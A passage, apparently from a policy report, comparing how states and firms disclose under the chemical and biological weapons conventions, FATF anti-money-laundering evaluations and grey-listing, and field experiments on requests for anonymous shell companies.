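| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

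No country may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. These limits exempt small operators on the assumption that danger grows with quantity, as do the compute thresholds in some AI rules. The ban covers more than the listed chemicals, because any toxic chemical is a weapon if someone intends to use it as one. Chlorine is not on any schedule because waterworks everywhere need it, but Syrian government forces used it more often than any other chemical in the civil war.

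Inspectors give 48 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 2 plant and may stay for up to four days. At Schedule 3 plants and other chemical factories, they give five days' notice and may stay for one day. They compare the plant with its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. In a normal year before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections among roughly 5,000 eligible sites, so an average site had about a 5 per cent chance of a visit. Inspectors visit riskier plants more often. Still, in the filing model, a state facing a 5 per cent chance of detection files honestly only if the loss from getting caught is more than 20 times what it would save by making a paper filing instead.

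A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a *challenge inspection*. The inspection can begin within 12 hours of notice, and the accused state cannot refuse it (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). No government demanded one in the convention's first 25 years. An inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser, and governments with good evidence may not want to reveal how they got it.

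### Joining and filing late

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals with non-members. Since April 2000 the ban has also covered nearly all trade in Schedule 2 chemicals. Non-members buying Schedule 3 chemicals must certify what they are for. The American chemical industry's trade association warned in 1997 that staying out could cost up to $600 million a year in exports, about 1 per cent of the industry's total, and the Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside. The first three have evidently decided that their security interests outweigh the trade.

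The trade limits give states a reason to join but almost no reason to declare honestly afterward, because they apply only to states that stay out. A member that files a false declaration keeps its access to the chemicals unless the other members decide to take it away.

Dozens of the first members missed the 30-day deadline, some by years. Most had no weapons, little chemical industry and no official who knew how to fill in the forms, which is the kind of failure Chayes and Chayes would expect. OPCW staff sent reminders, ran training courses and helped governments draft the laws they needed to collect the data.

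The United States was late for a different reason. It declared its weapons on time in May 1997 but left out its industry, because the government had no legal power to demand the data from private companies. Congress passed a law granting that power in October 1998, and the Commerce Department published its regulations at the end of 1999. The industry declaration reached The Hague in the spring of 2000, about three years late. Meanwhile, inspectors were visiting plants in Europe and Japan, and governments there complained that their companies faced inspections while American competitors did not. These complaints may have sped up the American declaration, but no formal penalty did. The OPCW first suspended a member's rights in 2021, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), so none of these late filers had lost rights before then.

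Some early declarations revealed a great deal. In 1997 India declared a stockpile of chemical weapons, five years after it and Pakistan had disclaimed them in a joint statement. Eight members eventually declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and by July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of all of it. Most of the tonnage, however, belonged to Russia and the United States, which had both largely decided to get rid of it before the convention existed. In 1985 Congress ordered the US Army to destroy most of its stocks, and in 1990 the two governments agreed to stop production and make deep cuts.

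Inspectors were much better at confirming what states had declared than at finding what they had left out. Libya joined in 2004 and declared a stock of mustard gas. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new government declared several hundred filled munitions that he had kept back. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. Six months later, attackers used Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent that Russia had never declared, against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. Members did not add Novichok agents to the schedules until 2019.

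### Syria's declaration under Assad

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. The United States prepared to bomb Syria, which joined the OPCW under Russian and American pressure to avoid air strikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria acceded on 14 September and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. The chemicals left the country by ship in 2014 to be destroyed elsewhere, and inspectors later verified the destruction of all 27 facilities. Syria made this large concession in the middle of a civil war because it was threatened with bombing, since it had shown no interest in the ordinary benefits of membership.

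The declaration was also badly incomplete. The OPCW set up a team in 2014 to question Syria about it, and by 2021 Syria had amended it 17 times. The team listed 26 unresolved issues, only seven of which have since been settled. In November 2018, for example, inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a research centre in Barzah that Syria could not satisfactorily explain. The United Nations disarmament chief also raised the unauthorised movement of two cylinders linked to a chemical attack in Douma. Consultations then lapsed for more than two and a half years before a United Nations official reported a new round in late 2023. As in North Korea, where IAEA inspectors found plutonium dust, the chemical traces showed that the declaration was wrong but did not lead inspectors to the missing weapons.

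Syria went on using such weapons in the meantime. Fadel Abdulghany, who runs a Syrian human rights monitoring group, sets out the legal sequence in an article of his (Abdulghany (2026), in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights in the Organisation*). In April 2020, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Al-Lataminah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. That July, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to do the following:

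- declare the facilities behind the attacks;
- declare all the chemical weapons it still had;
- resolve the open questions about its original declaration.

Syria did none of this. In April 2021, the members took away its rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office in the organisation's bodies. It could still attend meetings and submit documents, and it remained bound by all its duties.

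This disclosure condition was unusually clear. Syria had a written list of what it had to do to end the suspension, and President Bashar al-Assad's government did none of it in its remaining three and a half years in power. The right to vote in The Hague was probably worth very little to a government already under heavy Western sanctions. Only the Security Council could have imposed a much larger penalty, and Russia used its veto there to protect Syria.

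### Syria after Assad

Assad fled in December 2024, and OPCW teams were back at work in Syria by March 2025. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that Syria had declared 26 locations, but that inspectors now have information on more than 100 others that may have played a part in the programme. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20 locations, interviewed former weapons scientists and received 37 boxes of documents. Samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents.

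The search has had setbacks. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Regional fighting forced OPCW staff to leave Syria in March 2026. Syria's ambassador told the Security Council in September that Israeli attacks had repeatedly halted inspections and endangered the teams (United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026)).

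*Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that in May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type used in the Ghouta attack. The next month, Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first declared chemical weapons destroyed in Syria since 2014. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) adds that in early November a team identified what it believes is equipment for making or using such weapons. On 26 November, Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*).

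The bombs make it hard to accept the Russian representative's argument at the September meeting that the OPCW's staff had dragged out the case for a decade to put pressure on Syria. Fernando Arias, then the head of the OPCW, said in May that the bombs confirmed what his staff had maintained since 2014, that the old government "withheld information" (Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*). However, the munitions that Syria declared in June were empty, and nobody yet knows how much undeclared nerve agent or mustard gas remains, if any.

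Syria recovered its rights before it had met the original terms. OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) allowed the Executive Council to restore them on the basis of "any progress made". The Council did so by consensus on 9 July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (DW), although 19 of the 26 issues were still open. It would have been odd to keep punishing the people who overthrew Assad for what he had hidden, and a full accounting may take years. But members had replaced a precise condition with a judgement about good faith, and another suspended state could ask for the same treatment.

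The prospect of recovering these rights may have encouraged the new government a little. A better explanation for its openness is that it now had little to lose by disclosing honestly (in the filing model, c had fallen almost to zero). The secrets belonged to its enemy, and exposing them helped it win foreign recognition and aid.

### The biological weapons forms

The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, making and keeping biological weapons, but it does not oblige members to report anything about themselves. They agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year in order to reduce suspicion, and expanded the system in 1991. The six forms now in use cover:

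- high-security laboratories and research on defence against biological weapons;
- outbreaks of disease;
- policy on publishing research;
- relevant laws;
- past weapons and defence programmes, back to 1946;
- vaccine factories.

The forms are due on 15 April, but the support unit accepts them at any time. Nobody verifies them, and a state that files nothing keeps its full rights. They are declarations in the broad sense of formal statements to a regime. But Daniel Feakes, the head of the support unit, told members in August 2025 that they are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification" (United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025)). Negotiators usually reserve the word "declaration" for something that others can use to judge compliance.

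Filing has nevertheless increased. The unit had received just over 2,300 sets of forms by August 2025, an average of about 60 a year since 1987. It received a record 113 in 2024 and had 102 by mid-August 2025, 14 more than at the same point a year earlier. The convention then had 189 members (CBW Events, *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6*, 2025), so 87 had not yet filed that year. The number that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35.

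Training probably accounts for some of this increase. Since 2022 the unit has held 55 training events for people from 145 member states. But the numbers had been rising since 2017, so training cannot explain all of it. Members filed more often without being threatened with exclusion. Many officials say they have no legal authority to demand the information from other ministries, a problem much like the one the American government had before 1998.

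Few people seem to read the forms, so a state could file every year for decades without anyone checking its answers. The unit surveyed about 60 officials at a workshop in 2024, and only 7 per cent, or about four people, regularly looked at other countries' submissions, while 59 per cent never or hardly ever did. About two-thirds of the submissions in 2025 were closed to the public, so outside groups could not contradict them as they do governments' torture reports. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence building measures*, list doubts about completeness and accuracy among the system's weaknesses, along with a lack of analysis.

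### What the Soviet Union left out

The Soviet Union helped draft the biological convention and became one of its three official custodians, along with Britain and the United States. Soon after signing the convention in 1972, it greatly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the new work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that passed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Over the years, tens of thousands of people worked in the wider programme on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

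The programme nearly came to light in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation believable, since anthrax occurs naturally in the region. The convention lets a member take a complaint to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. In the early 1990s, a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site.

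The Soviet government submitted forms from the first year of the exchange, 1987, but did not disclose its offensive programme. People who had worked on the programme revealed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. Pasechnik's account led the British and American governments to press the Soviet government privately. In January 1991 their experts visited four Soviet sites, where their hosts continued to deny that the programme existed.

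The form on past programmes was new in 1992, and Russia used it to admit to an offensive programme that had run from 1946 to March of that year. President Boris Yeltsin had acknowledged the programme before then, so the form recorded what defectors, foreign pressure and a change of government had already brought to light. American and British officials thought it left out much, especially about Biopreparat and the scale of production. That September, the three governments agreed to open sites to one another. Visits to civilian sites followed, but the arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s before any foreigner had inspected Russia's military biological laboratories.

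### Chemistry, biology and inspection

The two treaties differ in more than inspection. The chemical convention also has trade limits, a binding duty to report and a large professional staff, and its negotiators finished it after the Cold War, when the biggest possessors wanted to disarm. Any of these differences could explain why its members have disclosed more.

The number of known violations does not show whether states comply better with the chemical or the biological weapons convention, because only the chemical convention has inspectors to find hidden cheating. If equal numbers of states cheated on both, the chemical convention would have the longer list of known offenders. The absence of recent scandals under the biological convention may mean that few states cheat or that nobody is checking. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) argues that the convention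 helped prevent the wide spread of biological weapons that many commentators had feared. The convention may have helped, but armies also have practical reasons to avoid a weapon that is hard to aim and may infect their own side.

Biological weapons programmes are also harder to inspect than chemical ones. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, and making it requires particular ingredients whose sale governments can track. A biological programme can grow its stock from a vial in a freezer, so a threshold in kilograms would catch very little. The same fermenter can make vaccine one month and anthrax the next, and can be cleaned in between. Unlike sarin poisoning, an outbreak of disease can also be explained by natural causes, as the one at Sverdlovsk was for years, when it was blamed on bad meat.

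UN inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War overcame these difficulties. Iraq told them it had done only a little defensive biological research, but they obtained suppliers' records showing that it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, mostly in 1988. Its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, and some 17 tonnes were unaccounted for. In July 1995, Iraq admitted to making biological agents, and the following month, after a senior official defected, it admitted to having put them into bombs and missiles. The inspectors had Security Council powers, and Iraq was under an oil embargo, so an ordinary treaty inspectorate could not expect to do as well. But the case shows that inspectors can detect a biological weapons programme, at least a large one, if they can check a government's account against records kept by others.

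### Verification talks in 2026

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent the late 1990s negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Wasil and colleagues attribute the rejection to fears for commercial secrets, though American officials also argued that inspections would not catch a determined cheater. The chemical industry had similar secrets to protect, but it had helped design the inspections it would face under the Chemical Weapons Convention and stood to lose export sales if the United States did not join.

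In 2022 the members created a new working group, which decides by consensus. By the end of its session in August 2026, they had provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of the text of its final report. The talks are further from inspections than that figure suggests, because the passages on verification deal mainly with what a further working group should discuss and whether its results could be legally binding. The United States has raised questions about making them binding. Iran and Russia have objected to other parts of the text, and the long-running dispute over export restrictions continues. If the members fail to agree on the whole report, none of them has to stand by the parts it accepted.

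The annual meeting of BWC states parties in December 2025 could not adopt its rules of procedure, according to the *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). The working group has five days to finish its work at its last session, which is due to open on 7 December 2026. Any agreement would then go to a review conference in 2027, and the one after that is not until 2032.

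## Money laundering rules: peer evaluation and public listing

Almost every government in the world lets the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) examine its laws, courts and banks, although FATF has no founding treaty and no permanent inspectors. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money, and its members later extended its work to terrorist financing and the funding of weapons of mass destruction. Its standard consists of 40 Recommendations, which include making money laundering a crime and requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. No court can enforce the Recommendations, but governments comply partly because they want to stay off the *grey list*, which FATF publishes to identify countries with weak controls.

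### Who belongs

FATF has 40 members: 38 countries and territories, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. Nine regional bodies apply the same standard to everyone else, so more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to it. (Places such as Hong Kong, with financial laws of their own, count separately.)

An applicant for FATF membership must first show that it is "strategically important" (FATF, 2022, *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards*). This generally means having a large economy, big banks and open financial markets. The applicant must also commit in writing to the Recommendations and pass a full evaluation. Indonesia, the newest member, became an observer in 2018 and joined in October 2023, after its evaluation. A small country with excellent controls would not qualify. For most countries, then, good standing with foreign banks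 and governments is at stake, rather than membership.

FATF has rarely threatened a member's place. The clearest case is Austria, which allowed anonymous savings accounts. In February 2000 the other members announced that they would suspend Austria that June unless it moved to abolish these accounts. Austria had defended them for years but backed down before the deadline. The European Commission was also taking legal action over the accounts, so FATF's threat was not the only pressure on Austria, but the timing suggests that it mattered.

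Russia is the only suspended member. The other members suspended it in February 2023 because of its invasion of Ukraine, and FATF (2026) confirmed in *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 17-19 June 2026* that the suspension still stood. Because the suspension was a response to the war, it provides little evidence about whether the threat of suspension improves financial controls.

### How an evaluation runs

FATF calls its peer reviews *mutual evaluations*. They go through these stages:

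1. Months before the visit, the government sends in its laws and written answers on each Recommendation, followed by statistics and case examples meant to show that the laws work.
2. A team of experts from other governments, such as bank supervisors and prosecutors, visits for two or three weeks. They interview officials, and also banks, lawyers and other private firms.
3. The team drafts a report with ratings, which the government can dispute.
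4. Members debate the report at a plenary meeting and may change the ratings. After a further check for quality and consistency, FATF publishes it.
5. The country reports back on what it has fixed. Those with worse results go into *enhanced follow-up*, which requires more frequent reports.

The latest American evaluation took about nine months from the visit to publication. Pycraft (2026) dates the visit to 9 to 27 March 2026, adoption to October and publication to 1 December in *FATF US evaluation 2026*, a blog post on offshore finance that quotes the report at length.

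The report contains two sets of ratings. The first, *technical compliance*, covers whether the country has the required laws, regulations and procedures. Assessors rate the country as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant with each of the 40 Recommendations. The second, *effectiveness*, covers results. Assessors rate 11 outcomes as high, substantial, moderate or low, including whether criminals are prevented from hiding behind companies and trusts. A country with a very good money laundering law could score well for it on technical compliance without ever convicting anyone of the offence.

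The country must prove that its system works. A government that withholds its conviction statistics will probably get a lower rating, whereas a member of the Biological Weapons Convention can leave its forms blank without penalty. The government still chooses most of the evidence, but interviews with banks and comments from other countries on how well it cooperates with their investigators provide a partial check.

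### Better laws, weaker results

FATF reviewed the first 120 evaluations in the round that began in 2013. Satisfactory technical compliance had risen from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent by the end of 2021, but effectiveness was much lower.

| Countries evaluated | Technical compliance satisfactory | Effectiveness high or substantial |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
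| All 120 | 76% | 21% |

The 76 per cent figure probably means that the average country satisfied about three-quarters of the Recommendations, because the chart behind it averages ratings. The review's summary instead describes it as a share of countries. The comparison with 2012 is also only approximate, because FATF revised the Recommendations that year and the earlier evaluations used the old text.

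The scoring partly explains the gap between laws and results. FATF raised a country's technical ratings if it passed a missing law after its evaluation, but left the effectiveness ratings as they were in the original report, even if the country had since begun prosecuting launderers. For the Recommendation on assessing risk, this follow-up increased the share of countries with satisfactory laws from just over half to 75 per cent.

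Even so, re-scoring could hardly close a gap of 55 percentage points. The results were especially poor on *beneficial ownership*, meaning who really owns or controls a company. About 52 per cent of countries had adequate laws on it, but only 9 per cent were substantially effective. Researchers have tested the same weakness by posing as customers seeking an anonymous company.

Governments seem to have prepared for evaluations mainly when one was approaching. FATF looked at 59 of the reports and found that nearly two-thirds of the countries had finished a national assessment of their money laundering risks in the year before the visit. More than half had never done one before. The prospect of an evaluation clearly led governments to write these assessments, but often so late that officials had no time to act on them. FATF complained that many countries took a "tick box" approach. Downs and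 his co-authors would expect this, since passing a law is usually easier for a government than investigating its own banks.

A new round of evaluations, which puts more weight on results, produced its first two reports in late 2025, on Belgium and Malaysia. Assessors rated Belgium "moderate" on nine of the 11 outcomes, meaning each needs major improvements. Belgium is rich and has been evaluated for decades, so a lack of money or experience is a poor explanation for these ratings. Reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore followed in February 2026, and on Canada and Türkiye in June. Italy did well overall, but *Moneylaundering.com* reported in *Beneficial Ownership Gaps Mar Italy's Otherwise Solid FATF Scorecard* (2026) that FATF had criticised the country for blocking access, even by the police, to its national database of company owners. Countries in this round get a list of priority actions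 to complete within three years.

### On and off the grey list

A jurisdiction can come up for possible listing in three ways:

- It stays out of its regional body, or does not allow prompt publication of its evaluation.
- A FATF member or regional body nominates it because of a specific risk.
- It does badly in its evaluation.

The first of these is a disclosure condition in the strict sense, because a country can come under review simply for refusing to be examined in public. This probably helps explain why FATF has so few missing reports, which are a problem for the torture convention.

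In the round that began in 2013, a country did badly if it received unsatisfactory ratings on 20 or more Recommendations, or on three of the six that FATF considers essential. It also did badly if it was rated low on six or more outcomes, or low or moderate on at least nine, including at least two lows. Belgium's nine moderate ratings would not have been enough on their own.

Among countries with bad results, FATF gives priority for review to its own members, high-income countries and others with financial assets above $10 billion. It usually leaves the poorest countries alone unless they pose a serious risk. A country under review normally has a year to improve before any listing. If it falls short, FATF agrees an action plan with it, obtains a commitment from senior politicians and puts it on the grey list. The country comes off the list after it has completed all or nearly all of the plan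 and assessors have visited to confirm this. By 2022 FATF had publicly named more than 80 jurisdictions in this process, and more than 60 of them had made the changes and left.

FATF changes the list at almost every plenary. It added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea in February 2026. In June, it added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq and removed Algeria and Namibia. In October, it removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. It kept Vietnam on the list and put it "on notice" for slow reform, Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) reported for Reuters in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*. FATF will consider its next steps if Vietnam has made no tangible progress by the next plenary, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by the Finnish financial supervisor, Finanssivalvonta.

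Grey-listing has very little formal effect. FATF asks its members to take the listing into account when they assess risk, but it does not ask banks to apply extra checks to customers from these countries. The European Union does require extra checks for countries on its own list, which largely follows FATF's. Informally, a listing may make foreign banks more suspicious, delay payments and embarrass the country's finance minister.

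FATF also has a *black list*, currently of three countries. FATF asks for extra checks on dealings with Myanmar, and for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, such as closing their banks' foreign branches. No other country has faced countermeasures since FATF replaced its original listing process in 2007. Countermeasures have achieved little against these two countries, and in October 2026 FATF found that Iran had still not dealt with most of an action plan dating from 2016. However, both were already under heavy sanctions, and only the most resistant governments reach this stage, so the two cases are weak evidence of how the threat affects others.

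### The American ownership register

The United States shows that a powerful country can meet the standard on paper, abandon the reform and remain off the list. FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) found that serious gaps in the law kept investigators from getting accurate ownership information in time. Congress responded in 2021 with the Corporate Transparency Act, which requires most small companies to tell FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, who owns them. American police, banks and anti-corruption groups had wanted such a law for years, so FATF was one influence among several.

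Companies began filing in January 2024. Less than three months later, FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) announced that the United States had gone from non-compliant to largely compliant on the relevant Recommendation. FATF based the upgrade on a law that had barely begun to operate. Domestic companies filed about 15 million reports before FinCEN exempted them in March 2025. Sanneh (2026), in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*, writes that FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026, ending banks' hopes of using the register to check their customers.

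FinCEN also plans to delete the information it holds about American owners, and has asked the National Archives for permission to dispose of the exempt companies' reports. It cites privacy and data security. Those are reasonable concerns about a database of millions of people, most of whom own ordinary small businesses, though they would also have applied when Congress passed the law. Pycraft reports that the remaining rule covers an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year, while the original rule was meant to cover 32 million companies.

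In its 2026 evaluation, FATF gave the United States high or substantial ratings on nine of the 11 outcomes. The two low ratings were for ownership transparency, also rated low in 2016, and for the supervision of lawyers, accountants, estate agents and similar businesses. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) reports the same two gaps in a system that FATF otherwise considers "mature and highly capable". FATF placed the United States in enhanced follow-up and gave it three years to complete its priority actions, which include restoring the reporting of American owners.

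The United States' two low ratings are far too few for a listing under the thresholds of the last round. Those thresholds are based on the number of weaknesses, regardless of how serious each one is, so anonymous companies in the United States count as one failed outcome, just as they would in a much smaller economy such as Papua New Guinea. A listing might not have much effect on the United States anyway, because foreign banks can't easily stop dealing in dollars.

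### Does the money leave?

Listing seems to make most governments act, though the reason is disputed. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that markets enforce the rules. In her account, international banks treat a listing as a warning and move money elsewhere, and the government passes the missing laws to win it back. Morse found that listed states made terrorist financing a crime sooner than unlisted ones, and that the difference was larger for states with closer ties to foreign banks. She also found that cross-border bank liabilities (mainly deposits and debt securities) fell when a country was on the list.

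In a conference draft, *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) re-examined the second finding. Morse's quarterly data for 2010 to 2015 contained 3,288 observations and included 47 listed countries. Her model controlled for inflation, debt and other economic conditions, and dropped any observation that lacked one of these figures. That left 656 observations and only ten of the listed countries.

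Case-Ruchala and Nance first reproduced her result. They then removed the economic controls, which barely changed it, and brought back the missing countries. They also repeated the analysis with portfolio investment, meaning foreign holdings of shares and bonds, which investors can sell quickly. The table below gives their estimates as percentages, with ranges calculated from their standard errors.

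| What they tested | Observations | Change while listed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank liabilities, small sample, with controls | 656 | −15% | −22% to −7% |
| Bank liabilities, small sample, no controls | 656 | −14% | −21% to −6% |
| Bank liabilities, all 47 listed countries, no controls | 2,680 | −3% | −6% to +1% |
| Portfolio investment, with controls | 488 | −2% | −10% to +7% |
| Portfolio investment, no controls | 2,224 | −6% | −25% to +17% |

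The large fall in bank liabilities therefore came from an unrepresentative set of countries. The results from the fuller sample do not rule out a fall of up to about 6 per cent, and the broader portfolio test is so imprecise that it could have missed a loss of a quarter. The fuller bank test also has no economic controls. Adding them made little difference for ten countries, but they could still matter for the other 37. If investors left after a bad evaluation but before the listing, comparing listed and unlisted periods would also understate the damage.

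Other research is also divided. Case-Ruchala and Nance later studied foreign direct investment and World Bank aid, and again found no significant effect. But economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. It is hard to see why a loss that large wouldn't show up more clearly in the other data.

Case-Ruchala and Nance suggest that governments hurry because officials believe listing causes financial damage, even if the money mostly stays. A German finance ministry official told Nance that the lists were essential because governments feared the economic harm. When asked for an example, he replied, "It's simply believed."

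Their interviews with people in bank compliance suggest why the harm might be small. Banks already screen customers against many lists, including those of the United Nations, the European Union and the US Treasury, and buy databases that identify risky individuals and their associates. A warning about a whole country adds little. Banks make sure their software includes the FATF list because regulators expect it, but this may be a box-ticking exercise.

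The explanation is plausible, and it fits the filing model, in which a state responds to the loss it expects. It also does not contradict Morse's finding about faster law-making, as Case-Ruchala and Nance acknowledge. But officials may be partly right to worry, because data on capital flows would not show the extra paperwork and slower payments that a country's banks complain about to the finance ministry. The action plan could also have a separate effect, because it specifies which laws a government should pass and by when, and foreign officials keep checking. Chayes and Chayes would call this management rather than punishment. None of these studies separates the effect of the plan from that of the listing that comes with it.

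The explanation matters for anyone who wants to copy the system. If investors really withdrew their money from listed countries, they would keep doing so as long as the list was informative. But if the threat works only because governments believe investors will leave, it could fade once enough governments had been listed and noticed that little happened.

### Charities and unwanted customers

Some governments have used the standard against their critics. Under Recommendation 8, countries should protect charities from abuse by terrorist financiers. In December 2020, a year after a poor evaluation, Turkey passed a law that was nominally about the financing of weapons of mass destruction. It also let the interior minister suspend association leaders facing terrorism charges, which Turkish prosecutors bring very freely. Uganda went on the grey list in February 2020. That December, weeks before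 an election, its authorities froze the bank accounts of several civil society groups over alleged terrorist financing, and unfroze them only after the vote.

Both governments had motives independent of FATF. Turkey had already closed more than a thousand associations by decree after the attempted coup of 2016. But a government under evaluation can present a repressive law as an international obligation, and other governments that want it to pass more financial crime laws may be slow to object.

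FATF replies that its standard does not call for such measures and that these governments are misapplying it. In 2016 it withdrew its earlier claim that charities were particularly vulnerable to terrorist abuse, and in 2023 it revised Recommendation 8 to say that countries should take focused measures in proportion to the risk. While Turkey was on the grey list, from October 2021 to June 2024, FATF publicly urged it to concentrate its supervision on charities that posed a real risk. The 2020 law was still in force when Turkey left the list.

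Banks can do similar damage without any political motive. *De-risking* means dropping a whole class of customers, such as aid agencies or money transfer firms, instead of checking them one by one. Finanssivalvonta repeats FATF's position that banks should not de-risk in response to a grey-listing, and that humanitarian aid and migrants' payments to their families must keep flowing. In June 2026 FATF amended Recommendation 6, on terrorist sanctions, so that sanctions do not block money and goods needed for humanitarian aid. This should help aid agencies that banks turn away for fear of breaking sanctions law. It does less about the cost of checks, which a bank can avoid by closing the account of a small charity that earns it little.

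## Field tests of what firms do under peer-reviewed rules

For *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers to see which firms break FATF's rules, which FATF's own assessors do not do. The three asked thousands of firms to sell them companies whose owners nobody could trace.

A *shell company* has no business of its own, but it can hold a bank account and own property. Most serve legal purposes. Criminals benefit from a shell company when investigators can trace dirty money to it but not to its real owner, so FATF expects governments to be able to find that owner. At the time of the study, hardly any official company register recorded owners, so in practice the rule depended on whether *incorporation firms*, which set up companies for clients, asked for proof of identity.

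### Asking for an untraceable company

The researchers invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Nearly half the firms were American. Nobody keeps a full list of such firms, so the team found them through internet searches, which probably missed the ones that avoid publicity. Each consultant wanted to set up a company to limit his liability, cut his taxes and keep his affairs confidential, all of which can be legal. He asked which identity documents he would have to send.

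Some firms received only this basic request. For the rest, the researchers added details such as a mention of the international rules, an offer to pay extra for ignoring them, or a sign that the client was risky. One risky client came from a very corrupt country and worked in government procurement. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, any consistent difference in the replies should come from the wording.

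A reply counted as fully compliant if it asked for photo identification certified by a notary or someone similar, partially compliant if it asked only for an ordinary copy, and non-compliant if it asked for no photo identification.

Of all replies, including refusals, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification and 22 per cent asked for none. The 22 per cent is the more worrying figure, because the 48 per cent includes firms that wanted a plain passport copy, which would at least give the police a name to start from. Of the firms willing to sell a company, about two-thirds did not ask for certified identification. One firm offered to arrange anonymity "for an extra $25" for a client whose email suggested a link to terrorism.

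*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) found that about 60 per cent of all emails got no reply and 8.7 per cent produced an offer with no identification required. At that rate, a client who wrote to 25 firms picked at random would have about a 90 per cent chance of at least one such offer. If half of the offending firms reformed, he would have to write to about 50 for the same chance. A criminal needs only one seller, so even fairly high compliance does little to stop him.

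### Telling firms about the rules

Chayes and Chayes blame most breaches on confusion or lack of means, so a firm that learns the rule should be more likely to follow it. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, tested this with about 2,200 email requests to 1,639 firms in 176 countries. All the clients came from rich countries with little corruption. About half the emails made only the basic request. The others cited the FATF rule, sometimes with a warning about legal penalties or a remark that reputable businessmen want "to do the right thing". In those emails, the client then made clear that he would still rather not disclose much.

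| Added to the email | Full compliance, all firms | Full compliance, tax havens | Refusal, tax havens | No reply, tax havens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 40% | 6% | 35% |
| The rule | 17% | 41% | 4% | 26% |
| The rule and penalties | 16% | 24% | 5% | 45% |
| The rule and an appeal to good conduct | 16% | 36% | 14% | 23% |

None of the additions significantly raised full compliance, and the small falls across the whole sample could be due to chance. Firms in the mostly rich countries of the OECD showed no measurable reaction, but firms in tax havens did. When the email mentioned penalties, fewer tax-haven firms asked for certified identification, but more did not reply, probably because careful firms dropped the client. When the email appealed to good conduct, although the sender wanted to avoid the rule, more of them refused him outright.

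The emails therefore gave firms information about the rule but also showed that the client wanted to get round it, which made the client look worse than one who never mentioned the rule. A firm that already knew the rule learned only that this client was a risk. Still, in a later survey about 70 per cent of firms did not know the international standard, so the information was new to many, and it did not make them stricter. A letter from a regulator might have worked better.

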